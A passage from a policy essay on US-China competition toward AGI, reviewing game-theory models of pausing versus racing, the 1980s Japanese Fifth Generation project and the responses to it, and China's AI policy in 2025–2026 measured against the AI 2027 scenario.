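When C is 5, equal rivals might pause or might race out of distrust, but unequal rivals would both pause. The leader has little to fear from pausing, and the follower's chance of winning is too small to justify the danger.

When C is 3, the leader pauses but the follower races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. If a government built up its compute and then slowed down for safety, its weaker rival could use the pause to try to overtake it. A large lead can therefore make a joint pause easier or harder, depending on how much the follower fears losing control.

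These results depend on an unusual meaning of "pause". If both countries pause, one of them still develops superintelligence, and does so safely. Even a country that pauses while an equal rival races has an 18 per cent chance of winning. Pausing here is therefore closer to careful development than to a complete halt. A complete halt would mean giving up superintelligence, so it could be much harder to accept, especially for the leader.

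The threshold for C also depends on the 15 per cent risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. They note that median estimates for human extinction alone are nearer 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, equal rivals could agree to pause only if C were above about 2.9, instead of 1.6.

Roussel and colleagues accept that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium, but argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it will be safe. Much of their evidence concerns American opinion and Western institutions, and little of it shows how dangerous China's leaders think superintelligence is, although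 the model depends on both countries being afraid.

### Racing as a trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence undermine that case. The case assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

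If both assumptions hold, a racing state faces three dangers. Its rivals have good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The AI has to improve extremely fast to be decisive, and people are most likely to lose control of it when it improves that fast. If people do keep control, the few who hold it could overpower their own country's institutions.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but their explanation works only in this order.) Each country therefore prefers to hold back if the other does, and will race only if it expects the other to race.

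With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

This result depends on valuing racing alone at 2. If it were worth 12 and the other payoffs stayed the same, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. A government that expected to build superintelligence without provoking a war or losing control might well put the value that high. *The Manhattan Trap* shows that such a government needs a reason to expect a safe victory, but doesn't rule out that a government could have one.

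Its example also shows how a rational country could choose to race. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if the United States builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control, building is the safer choice. They would hold back only if they thought the chance of China building it was below 10 per cent. In that case, believable information about China would do more to prevent a race than further warnings about AI.

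Obtaining that information can itself be dangerous. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating often reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence should be easier to inspect than AI in general, because it would need huge data centres and would not yet be part of the wider economy. They add that inspection could become harder if developers trained a model across many sites or needed less compute.

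### Countries outside the race

All of these games have two players. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) also covers other countries, using a model without equations. It assumes that governments fail to agree on limits and that AI eventually automates the main parts of AI research. In the model, the country with the best AI then improves its AI fastest, so its lead grows until no one can resist it.

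Under these assumptions, a race between superpowers ends in permanent dominance by one of them, loss of human control over AI, or a major war that begins when the trailing superpower attacks. An attack is most likely if the trailing country can see clearly that it is losing. Transparency could therefore be dangerous before rivals agree to hold back, although it helps them detect cheating afterward.

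Middle powers lack the compute to compete and have few ways to stop the superpowers. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a race by withholding parts of the chip supply chain, but Amadori and colleagues expect the superpowers to build their own supply chains within a few years. The threat would weaken as that happened, so these countries have a reason to bargain early.

Some middle powers could threaten to use nuclear weapons. Such a threat would be hard to believe, because it would be unclear which step in AI development would trigger it, and they could not carry it out gradually.

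The remaining option, which Amadori and colleagues call the "Vassal's Wager", is for a middle power to ally itself with one superpower and hope that it wins. For the wager to succeed, the superpower has to win the race, keep control of its AI and avoid a war with its rivals. It then has to respect the sovereignty of an ally that can no longer resist it. The ally could help the superpower win, for example by supplying chips or electricity, but this might make the trailing superpower more likely to attack.

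These conclusions follow from the claim that access to the best AI outweighs everything else. Amadori and colleagues find the future much harder to predict if progress levels off before AI can automate AI research. Middle powers would still be at risk, because foreign companies could automate large parts of their economies and leave them with less diplomatic influence. But if CNAS is right that a state has to turn AGI into wealth and influence at a reasonable cost, a middle power that used AI well could remain important without siding with the state it expects to win. Amadori and colleagues' model also assumes that states reach no international agreement, so it can't show whether one is possible.

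### When the countries differ

The RAND report's model has two identical countries whose companies follow government orders, so it cannot show how a country's system of government or sources of money would change its reaction. Abraham and colleagues also note that the United States may be concentrating on frontier models while China concentrates on spreading the technology, a difference that their single payoff for each country cannot represent.

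Their payoff rules can still show how a difference between the countries might matter. If one country in the earlier example, where A is 100, B is 40, x is 0.3 and c is 5, were better at copying, so that coming second was worth 80 to it, it would prefer mutual restraint. But the other country would still accelerate whatever the first did, and the first would then accelerate too, because that gives it 85 rather than 81, so both would race although only one wanted to.

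The result changes if coming second is worth more than coming first, perhaps because the follower avoids the cost of invention. If second place is worth 110, the copying country stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates, which resembles a diffusion strategy. Players in RAND's exercise disagreed about whether a first-mover advantage would last, which is in effect a disagreement about the size of A − B.

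The source of funding would probably matter most through the returns a project seeks before AGI arrives. A private company may need to show its investors steady growth, and accelerating could bring in the revenue to do so. A state-funded project can survive longer without sales, but its government may want results before a political deadline.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, adds part of domestic politics to the model. Each country first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry, beyond what it needs for domestic reasons. Then, in each round until AGI arrives, each country can comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret.

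A government that doesn't know what its own companies are doing can't prove to a rival that it is keeping an agreement. Domestic measures such as compute registers, licences and data-centre audits therefore affect whether other countries can trust it. Sytsma and Moon find that whether mutual restraint is feasible depends on the rival that finds transparency more burdensome. They suggest that the other country could help that rival build oversight, for example through shared monitoring platforms.

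The obstacles to transparency could differ greatly between systems of government. An American administration may have to overcome lawsuits and resistance from companies to find out what they are doing. Chinese officials can probably get this information more easily but may be much less willing to let foreigners check it. Either obstacle could prevent an agreement that both governments wanted.

In this model, fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but a country that cheats just to be first is deterred only if it expects to be caught. Detection also deters less as AGI approaches, because less time remains for punishment. Sytsma and Moon therefore want governments to prepare measures that would tie a country's position after AGI to its earlier conduct. These measures are more credible the earlier they exist, since a country with a decisive lead could ignore them.

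*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between companies. When the market exceeds a critical size, firms race even though they expect AGI to bring them a loss, whereas in smaller markets they expect to gain from reaching it. Consolidation, limits on resources or a cautious public competitor can improve the outcome in some circumstances. A government might therefore merge its companies to make development safer, but a rival that saw only the concentration of compute might conclude that the government was preparing to race.

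Roussel and colleagues point out that an American administration also competes for votes every four years, so its choices may not serve the country's long-term interest. The threat of retaliation sustains cooperation in the repeated games, but a party that expects to lose office soon has less reason to worry about retaliation several years later.

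## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project: a past case with a known outcome

The game-theory models show what governments would do if they weighed gains and dangers in a particular way. A past case can show what governments actually did and how people's fears at the time compared with later events.

In the early 1980s, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) brought company engineers together in one institute to build computers for artificial intelligence. Within two and a half years, the United States, Britain and the European Community had all started programmes that many people saw as responses to the Japanese project.

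### What Japan planned

Japan announced its Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in October 1981 (Warren, 1982, *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact*). In April 1982 MITI set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to run it. Earlier generations of computers differed mainly in their components, such as vacuum tubes and then transistors, whereas the fifth was supposed to differ in its ability to reason from stored knowledge.

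ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes a computer based on logic programming. The programmer gives it facts and rules, and it works out what follows from them. Given the rules that every whale is a mammal and every mammal breathes air, it can work out that whales breathe air, although nobody wrote a program to answer that question. Harder problems need many such inferences, so ICOT wanted many processors to work on them at once. It planned to have a prototype by the end of the project.

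*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total investment at ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. The dollar figure assumes 130 yen to the dollar. At the 1982 rate of roughly 250, the total would be about $217 million.

The engineers came from companies on three-year assignments, then returned to them. According to ICOT's *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, the work had three stages, and ICOT planned each one in detail at the end of the one before. In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, an outside evaluator still thought that ICOT had fixed too much in advance for ten years of basic research.

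Histories give different end dates for the project. The ten-year plan ran to 1992, ICOT spent another year on final work and evaluation, and in April 1993 it began a two-year follow-on project to adapt the technology to ordinary computers.

### Strategic Computing

The American military responded through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research that might have military uses. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reconstructs the origins of that response from interviews and internal papers. DARPA commissioned the history but stopped funding it before it was finished.

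Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, believed that budget cuts in the 1970s had left American computer scientists without enough money to pursue their good ideas. He proposed a large new programme to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was presenting its plan. His first written proposal, in September 1982, asked for $648 million to $730 million over six years. He justified the request by citing competition with Japan, which he said planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology.

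By May 1983 the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the main threat in Kahn's proposal. The final plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), made its case on military and technical grounds. It offered the army an autonomous vehicle, the air force a computer assistant for pilots, and the navy a system to help commanders manage a battle. DARPA wanted $50 million in the first year and about $600 million over five years.

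Cooper had visited Japan and thought its researchers were far behind the Americans and on the wrong technical path. But Japan was his best argument in Congress. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained to him that the administration seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat, and recommended giving DARPA substantially more than it had requested. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted to Roland and Shiman. President Reagan signed the funding into law on 8 December 1983.

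Cooper used Japan mostly as a pretext, though it was a real reason for many in Congress to support the programme. Kahn wanted the programme anyway, but he did believe that other countries would use these technologies if the United States didn't. Reagan's military build-up also made money available. Roland and Shiman decline to guess whether the programme would have existed without any one of these influences.

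### MCC and the 1984 antitrust law

American companies organized their own response. In early 1982 William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, called 18 industry leaders to a meeting in Florida, and they agreed to form a joint research company, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). It opened in September 1983 with 19 members by Roland and Shiman's count, though other accounts give lower numbers. Members paid a fee to join and then chose which research to fund, in areas such as software, computer architecture and the automated design of chips. For three years, only the companies that had paid for a piece of research could use its patents.

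"It's time to play hardball with Japan," Norris said, according to Clifford (1984). He objected to Japan's policy of choosing particular industries for rapid growth. He had also proposed banning Japanese graduate students from American universities, but that idea failed.

The US National Academies reported in 1992 that the companies had set up MCC largely in response to the Fifth Generation project. The project probably does explain the timing, but American industry was already worried about Japanese chips. The Defense Department had started a programme to improve military chips in 1979, and 40 companies founded a cooperative in 1982 to fund university research on semiconductors. Japan's success in selling chips gave the companies a lasting reason to cooperate, and the Fifth Generation announcement made cooperation look urgent.

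Like the Japanese institute, MCC brought competitors together, but its money came almost entirely from its members. Many of them did not want government funds because of the red tape. By 1985 MCC's research budget was approaching $70 million a year.

Competitors that cooperated risked being found in breach of antitrust law. IBM and AT&T, which had recently faced antitrust investigations, declined to join MCC. In 1984 Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act, which eased the rules for joint research and cut the antitrust damages that participating companies could face to a third of the usual amount. By 1991 more than 173 research consortia had registered with the government. MCC had opened the year before the law passed, so the law made an existing response safer and easier for others to copy.

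### Alvey and ESPRIT

Britain could have joined Japan's project instead of competing with it. Japan invited Britain to take part, and a British mission of officials, academics and business people explored the idea in October 1981. A committee under John Alvey, head of research at British Telecom, then recommended a national programme.

The British government announced the Alvey Programme on 28 April 1983, at an expected cost of about £350 million over five years, according to Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament. The Alvey committee had wanted the state to pay 90 per cent of the cost of some industrial projects. Ministers limited the state's share to half because they feared companies with little of their own money at stake would lose interest in producing anything useful. Participants had to share results with their project partners. By July 1985 the government was providing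 £200 million, of which it had allocated £133 million to 192 projects (Hansard, 1985).

Japan's project clearly prompted Alvey but had less influence on its content. The programme covered chips, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and human-computer interaction, according to the encyclopedia entry *Alvey Programme*. Only the work on knowledge-based systems was close to ICOT's main aim. The programme was also an odd choice for Margaret Thatcher's government, which argued that the state should withdraw from the market. In *Policy-making in information technology*, Keliher (1987) set out to explain this contradiction. A foreign challenge probably made the exception easier to defend, but the spending followed the existing needs of British industry.

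The European Community's programme had the weakest connection with the Fifth Generation. Étienne Davignon, a European commissioner, initiated the European Strategic Programme for Research and Development in Information Technology (ESPRIT), which the Council of the European Communities approved on 28 February 1984. *Business Forums and Industrial Policy*, a history of the period, describes how a roundtable of 12 large companies helped to shape European technology policy. According to CORDIS's *European programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT), 1984-1988*, the official aims were to give European industry the technology it would need in the 1990s, encourage companies to cooperate and prepare common standards.

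European companies had fallen behind both American and Japanese ones, and they often preferred American partners to one another. Davignon could use Japan's plan to show that cooperation was urgent, but he would have had good reason to propose ESPRIT without it. Governments still disagreed about the cost. Davignon recalled in an interview with the European Commission that France offered 600 million, in what is now the euro, instead of the 900 million to 1 billion requested.

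Davignon also sought cooperation with Tokyo. He helped negotiate a wide-ranging agreement between Japan and the Community in 1983, according to the EU-Japan Centre for Industrial Cooperation.

### What people feared and what happened

The best-known warning was *The Fifth Generation* (1983), by the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck. They argued that Japan was about to take over artificial intelligence, a field Americans had invented, while the United States failed to see the danger. Feigenbaum repeated the warning to Congress and recommended DARPA, which had funded his research for years, as part of the answer. Many colleagues called him "chicken little".

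Japan did not take over the field. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces a June 1992 New York Times report that the project had missed many of its goals and that Japanese computer companies did not want the technology. The computer industry had developed in a different direction since 1982. The Japanese government was willing to give the project's software to anyone, including foreigners.

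Researchers who knew the project well judged it more favourably. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised it for showing that logic could guide the design of both machines and software, and for the large gains in speed from parallel processing. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that critics who complain about the lack of commercial products misunderstand the project, which was basic research. This is a fair defence of ICOT, and it makes the foreign alarm look even less justified, since basic research was unlikely to give Japan control of the computer industry within ten years.

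DARPA's programme also missed its main goal. By 1993 it had spent just over $1 billion without producing the intelligent machines it had promised. DARPA cancelled the autonomous vehicle and the pilot's assistant, but the navy received two useful planning systems, and the speech recognition work met or exceeded its targets. Some people think DART, a program for planning military transport, contributed enough to the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything DARPA had spent on AI.

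The American lead over Japan in AI and software engineering grew during these years. Roland and Shiman give Strategic Computing only part of the credit, because many other programmes and companies contributed and Japan may have been on the wrong path anyway. If they are right, the United States might have kept its lead without Strategic Computing, but it would not have had some of the technology the programme produced.

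MCC quickly lost interest in its original rival. *A review of progress at MCC* (Fischetti, 1986) reported that by March 1986 MCC's objectives no longer included "beating Japan". Britain began to reduce Alvey's funding in 1988.

ESPRIT lasted longer. It received $2 billion for a second five-year phase despite a year of British opposition, according to The Scientist's *Esprit Funds 2nd Phase of Work*. It also became a model for the large research programmes that the European Union still runs. ESPRIT may have lasted because it served a European purpose that did not depend on Japan's progress. Philip Treleaven, a British adviser to the European Commission, thought the Fifth Generation's main effect abroad was on how governments organised research. He wrote in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that European companies and universities had rarely worked together before.

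### Testing forecasts against the case

The dates show how little governments knew when they responded.

| Programme | Formal start | Months after Japan's announcement | Money | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alvey | April 1983 | 18 | About £350 million over five years | British government and companies |
| MCC | September 1983 | 23 | Nearly $70 million a year by 1985 | Member companies |
| Strategic Computing | December 1983 | 26 | About $600 million planned over five years | US Defense Department |
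| ESPRIT | February 1984 | 28 | 900 million to 1 billion requested, in what is now the euro | European Community |

All four began during the first of ICOT's three stages, years before the prototype was due. Rivals were responding to an announced plan, and they overestimated it. The Japanese project cost an average of about $42 million a year over its ten years, even at the more generous exchange rate. That is less than the $50 million DARPA requested for the first year of its own program.

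Of the six responses, matching was by far the most common. Rivals matched the Japanese project's size and ambition but did not copy its design. Each used the institutions it already had. The American government worked through a defence agency, Britain shared costs with its companies, and the European Community brought together companies from different countries. Norris's proposal about students was an attempt at denial, and the talks with Japan were a mild form of bargaining. Relations stayed open enough for ICOT's managers to visit Britain in October 1985, after a British visit to the institute, according to Hansard. The histories mention no sabotage.

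Cooper's conduct is a problem for forecasts that start from what leaders believe. In *AI 2027*, China pools its companies after its leader becomes convinced that the race matters, and in RAND's exercises players' advice followed their views about AGI. Cooper did not think Japan was winning, yet he used its project to obtain hundreds of millions of dollars. The people who wanted money also helped tell politicians how serious the threat was. A forecaster should therefore also ask which agencies and companies already want a larger programme, and whether a rival's build-up would help them get it.

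The Fifth Generation project shows that governments can respond to a rival's plan, but one case can't show how often they will. The project is also famous partly because other countries reacted to it, so a forecaster who studies only such cases will overestimate how often governments match a rival's plan. A fairer test would include announcements that other governments ignored. Japan started another joint programme, Real World Computing, in 1992, and comparing foreign reactions to the two would show whether an ambitious announcement was enough to cause alarm.

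### Why the case is a weak guide to AGI

Japan was an American ally and depended on the United States for its defence. American companies feared losing sales to Japan, but few people thought that ICOT's computers could threaten American survival. A government that expects a rival's AGI to disarm it has a much stronger reason to consider sabotage or war, so the absence of both in the 1980s is weak evidence of what such a government would do.

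In the 1980s, the United States was ahead and was reacting to a plan by a country that hoped to catch up. The case is therefore some help in forecasting how Washington would respond to an ambitious Chinese programme. It is less useful for forecasting how China would respond to American concentration, because a government that is behind may not have enough chips to match its rival. Matching Japan's project was easy because ICOT had only about 100 engineers and its rivals already had strong researchers and computer companies.

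Governments also had time to spend a year or two on committees, budgets and legislation without falling far behind a ten-year project, while the players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise faced a twelve-month deadline. Overreacting to Japan was less dangerous, too. The worst result of exaggerating its chances was a billion dollars of research that missed its main goal, whereas a government that attacked a harmless AI project by mistake could start a war.

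Japan's project did not succeed, so the case cannot show how its rivals would have responded to a working fifth-generation computer. Memory chips give a small hint, because Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in that industry. The American government and chipmakers jointly funded SemaTech, a manufacturing consortium meant to help American companies catch up, only a few years after many of MCC's members had tried to keep government money out of their research.

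## How China's system of government responded to the American lead, 2025 and 2026

Unlike Japan's rivals in the 1980s, China in 2025 and 2026 was reacting to products that already worked. The Chinese government pushed businesses to use AI, supported domestic chips, reversed the sale of a start-up to an American company and tightened its control over exports of Chinese models. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that it had merged the country's leading laboratories, whereas in the scenario *AI 2027* it starts merging them in mid-2026.

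### Spreading AI and replacing Nvidia

After the White House published an AI Action Plan in the summer of 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), released its AI Plus plan on 26 August. The plan is mostly about using AI. The State Council wants the use of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The plan sets no target for AGI. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, a 2026 essay on Chinese industrial policy, notes that the plan mentions neither the United States nor competition.

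The State Council also promised support for AI chips, very large computing clusters and a national network connecting data centres. It made the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's top planning agency, responsible for coordination.

Ministries then set numerical targets for the plan. In January 2026 the industry ministry and other agencies issued guidance for manufacturing that calls for the deep application of three to five general-purpose large models, according to CSET's translation. American Affairs also lists targets of 1,000 industrial agents and 500 demonstration projects. By December the ministry had reported that more than 30 per cent of large industrial companies were using AI, according to *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай*, a news report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. That figure does not show how much the companies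 use AI or what they use it for.

The government also tried to reduce China's dependence on American chips. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes tax breaks, purchasing rules that guarantee demand for Chinese chips, and informal guidance to state-linked clouds and data centres to move away from Nvidia. This guidance leaves little public record of which imports officials discourage or how firmly. Imported chips still dominate the most advanced work.

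Local subsidies also favour Chinese-made compute. The city of Beijing refunds 40 per cent of the cost of renting it but only 30 per cent for foreign compute, according to American Affairs. After the refunds, a company pays the same for either if the list price of the Chinese compute is about 17 per cent higher. The extra refund would not make up for a large difference in quality, but it could sway a company that was nearly indifferent.

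### Undoing the sale of Manus

On 29 December 2025 the American company Meta announced that it had bought Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, reportedly for about $2 billion. Manus had moved from China to Singapore in June 2025 and later stopped serving customers in China. The NDRC nevertheless prohibited the purchase on 27 April 2026, in a one-line statement that did not name Meta (Michigan Public, 2026).

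The order against Meta's purchase of Manus came from an office that reviews foreign investment for security risks. Zhou (2026) thinks in *The Meta-Manus deal* that it was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign purchase in Chinese AI under rules that took effect in 2021. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* describes the review as a weapon that Beijing had never used publicly before. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* cites a Financial Times report that China had also restricted two of Manus's co-founders from leaving the country.

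Some of Manus's former investors bought it back in August, according to Semafor's *China’s AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026). The company said it resumed independent operations on 1 September (Global Times, *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*). By October it had raised $500 million (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*).

The order was a form of denial, because it kept a Chinese team's technology from an American company. It probably also warned other founders that moving to Singapore would not free them to sell their companies. But Manus went back to private investors and continued to compete. The government did not hand it to a state laboratory or a larger Chinese rival.

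### The reaction to Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It did not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave a limited version to about a dozen organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could repair their systems. One company therefore decided who could use the most capable model, a kind of concentration that chip counts do not capture.

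Claude was already officially unavailable in China, but many programmers there used it anyway. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* collects their first reactions, which were less hostile than one might expect. The technology outlet GeekPark published a defence of Anthropic's decision to withhold the model. Analysts at the consulting firm IDC in China were more worried, because Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals run much of the same open-source software as Western ones. Glasswing's members would learn about flaws in that software first, while Chinese companies would have to find and repair them on their own.

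Founder Park, a sister publication of GeekPark, warned that companies that rely on following the leader would be threatened if American companies stopped selling their best models. The followers could no longer copy those models through distillation, and would find it hard even to learn how the models solved problems. This matters for any forecast in which China keeps up by acquiring American technology, because the ways Kokotajlo lists for Chinese developers to learn from American ones depend largely on the Americans releasing products.

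The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* summarised a Bloomberg report of August 2026, in which people familiar with the matter said that Chinese officials saw Mythos as a potential cyber weapon and resented Anthropic's refusal to let China use it even for ordinary purposes. Washington had cut off all foreign access in June. Officials in Beijing were preparing responses, such as sanctions or a place on a list of restricted foreign firms, in case the United States punished Chinese AI companies. Anthropic does not operate in China, so these measures would have had little effect on it.

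Meanwhile the two governments started talking about AI again. Their only previous official dialogue on AI had taken place in Geneva in May 2024. On 24 April 2026, 17 days after the Mythos announcement, an American Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the agenda when Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Beijing in May. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* suggests that Mythos was a very important reason for this. The timing fits, but disputes over chips had already made AI a likely topic for the summit.

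Geopolitechs also reports that many Chinese analysts distrust such talks. They doubt that the United States wants mutual safety while it restricts China's access to chips, and they expect a later Congress or president to abandon any agreement. Some worry that joint testing would expose model weights, training data and code to American intelligence, though a promise would be hard to check without such access. Others fear that a two-country deal would weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries at the United Nations.

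The most concrete response came in July 2026, when Chinese officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models and toughening penalties for stealing AI technology. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) linked the talks partly to concern about Mythos.

In mid-October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including chip designs, agents and computing clusters. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, the draft covers models trained on "important data" that either have at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. Deploying such a model on servers abroad would count as an export. Technology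 that is already open source would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simpler procedure.

A few days later DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them abroad. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that foreigners could still use controlled models through websites and apps, because the rules apply to transferring the technology itself. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks the proposal was meant to show that Beijing could stop the flow of open models, though it was choosing not to.

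### How a priority becomes a programme

Yu quotes an official slogan that describes the system well: "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." The central government names a priority, local governments and state funds compete to serve it, and companies do the research.

In December 2023 the NDRC encouraged local governments to subsidise companies that rent compute for AI. Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and several other cities and provinces now offer compute vouchers, which usually cover 30 to 60 per cent of the bill. American Affairs reports that an ordinary voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, has offered up to $1.1 million. Local officials compete to offer subsidies because visible results in a priority industry help them win promotion. Provinces that want money from national funds usually have to add some of their own, which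 gives them a further reason to show results.

The central government plans some things more directly. Under the East Data, West Computing programme, which began in 2022, the NDRC designated eight computing hubs and ten data centre clusters so that companies in coastal cities could use cheap land and electricity inland. The state coordinates this compute, but many separate companies use the hubs.

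Competition between regions produces a lot of waste. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu 2025) quotes the Party secretary of Guangxi, a region of little importance to Chinese AI, who said it "cannot be absent" from the industry. In July 2025 Xi asked officials whether every province had to build up AI, computing power and electric vehicles. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin 2026) notes that Anhui province justified its AI investments by citing competition from other regions, not national security.

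China's system of government can spread a technology quickly because thousands of officials gain from promoting it. It is much worse at concentrating chips and researchers, because nearly all of those officials would lose something if their local company became part of a national project elsewhere.

### Who could order a merger?

An order to merge the leading laboratories would have to come from the top of the Communist Party, in practice from Xi and the Politburo Standing Committee. The State Council could then give the order legal form. The Council did something similar with data in October 2026, when it approved a new state company, the National Data Group, to develop the country's data resources. Global Times' *China establishes National Data Group in Xiong'an* reports that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Standing Committee, attended the opening. The state consolidated one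 input to AI in this case, but the laboratories stayed separate.

Ministries have narrower powers. The NDRC can block a foreign purchase and coordinate investment, and the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, oversees model registration. Lin accepts that Beijing can legally compel its companies, but thinks state goals and market incentives often conflict.

Rivalry between companies is one obstacle to a forced merger. ByteDance and Tencent have offered millions to hire researchers from competitors, and in May 2026 DeepSeek made a 75 per cent price cut on its latest model permanent. Z.ai and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, so a forced merger would also hurt outside shareholders and might frighten investors in other companies. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* argues that Xi learned from his earlier crackdown on technology companies that the state can't be relied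 on for frontier breakthroughs.

Many influential people also doubt the claims that would justify a merger. Fu cites the chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration, who said in 2025 that large models were still far from being real production tools. Song-Chun Zhu, who directs a state-backed programme to build AGI, complained that enthusiasm for large models had pushed basic research aside. Others expect AGI to come from robots and vehicles that learn from the physical world. But the heads of the start-ups Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai's Chinese name) believe in building AGI by making language models larger. American Affairs concludes that the central government has not settled on one approach. If it is unsure which will work, it has good reason to keep several going.

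Most of the scepticism that Fu collected dates from 2025 or earlier, and Chinese models have improved a great deal since. Mythos may also have changed some minds. According to American Affairs, there are new reasons to believe that Party officials take superintelligence seriously.

At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi called for AI to remain "always" under human control, and the commerce ministry used similar words to defend the October export rules. If China's leaders fear losing control of AI, they might be reluctant to order a crash programme, especially one that relied on AI to improve itself. But the same fear might also make them want the state to hold the most dangerous models, so that private companies could not release them.

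RAND's research on China's industrial policy identifies tighter public finances and changing relations between the central and local governments as emerging constraints.

### Testing *AI 2027*'s forecast

The table compares the main steps of the merger in *AI 2027* with the public record.

| Step in the story, from mid-2026 | Public record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The leader commits to a race for AGI | Xi praises the state's ability to concentrate resources, but official targets mostly concern the use of AI |
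| Companies share ideas, then model weights, and divide up tasks | Some companies publish weights for anyone to use, while competing on price |
| The best researchers join one collective | Companies hire researchers away from one another |
| Most new chips go to a single site | Companies train on separate clusters |

The number of competitors was growing. Official counts of Chinese AI companies rose from about 5,100 in July 2025 to more than 6,600 in December 2026. Many of these companies only build applications, so new model developers are better evidence of growing competition. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reported in October that three large companies from elsewhere in the technology industry had started building language models from scratch, and compared them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash. That month DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion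 with Tencent's backing. If capital concentrates around DeepSeek, the cause will be the market rather than a government merger.

China may also have had less compute than in the story. Global Times' *China’s full-stack AI ecosystem matures* gives a national total of 2,592 exaflops (billions of billions of operations a second) at the end of September, up 146 per cent in a year. If the total counts 16-bit operations, as Chinese official figures usually do, it equals about 2.6 million H100e. Drawing a straight line between the story's totals for mid-2026 and February 2027 gives nearly 4 million for the same date. The official figure may leave out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, so the difference is only suggestive.

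Public evidence may not reveal a secret project. ChinaTalk writer Irene Zhang points out that China hid the early years of its nuclear weapons programme, that satellites can't show which chips a data centre contains, and that no one has a reliable estimate of China's compute. She adds that a secret laboratory would need people from a small circle of star researchers who know one another. The merger in *AI 2027* would be harder to hide than a single laboratory because it takes most new chips and most of those researchers.

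Suppose a forecaster had given such a merger a 30 per cent chance of starting by the end of 2026, and thought outsiders would have an 80 per cent chance of noticing it. If no reports of a merger appeared, the estimate should fall to about 8 per cent, or to about 20 per cent if the chance of noticing were only 40 per cent. The forecast therefore looks wrong on timing, but the lack of reports is weaker evidence against a small hidden project.

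### A milder kind of consolidation

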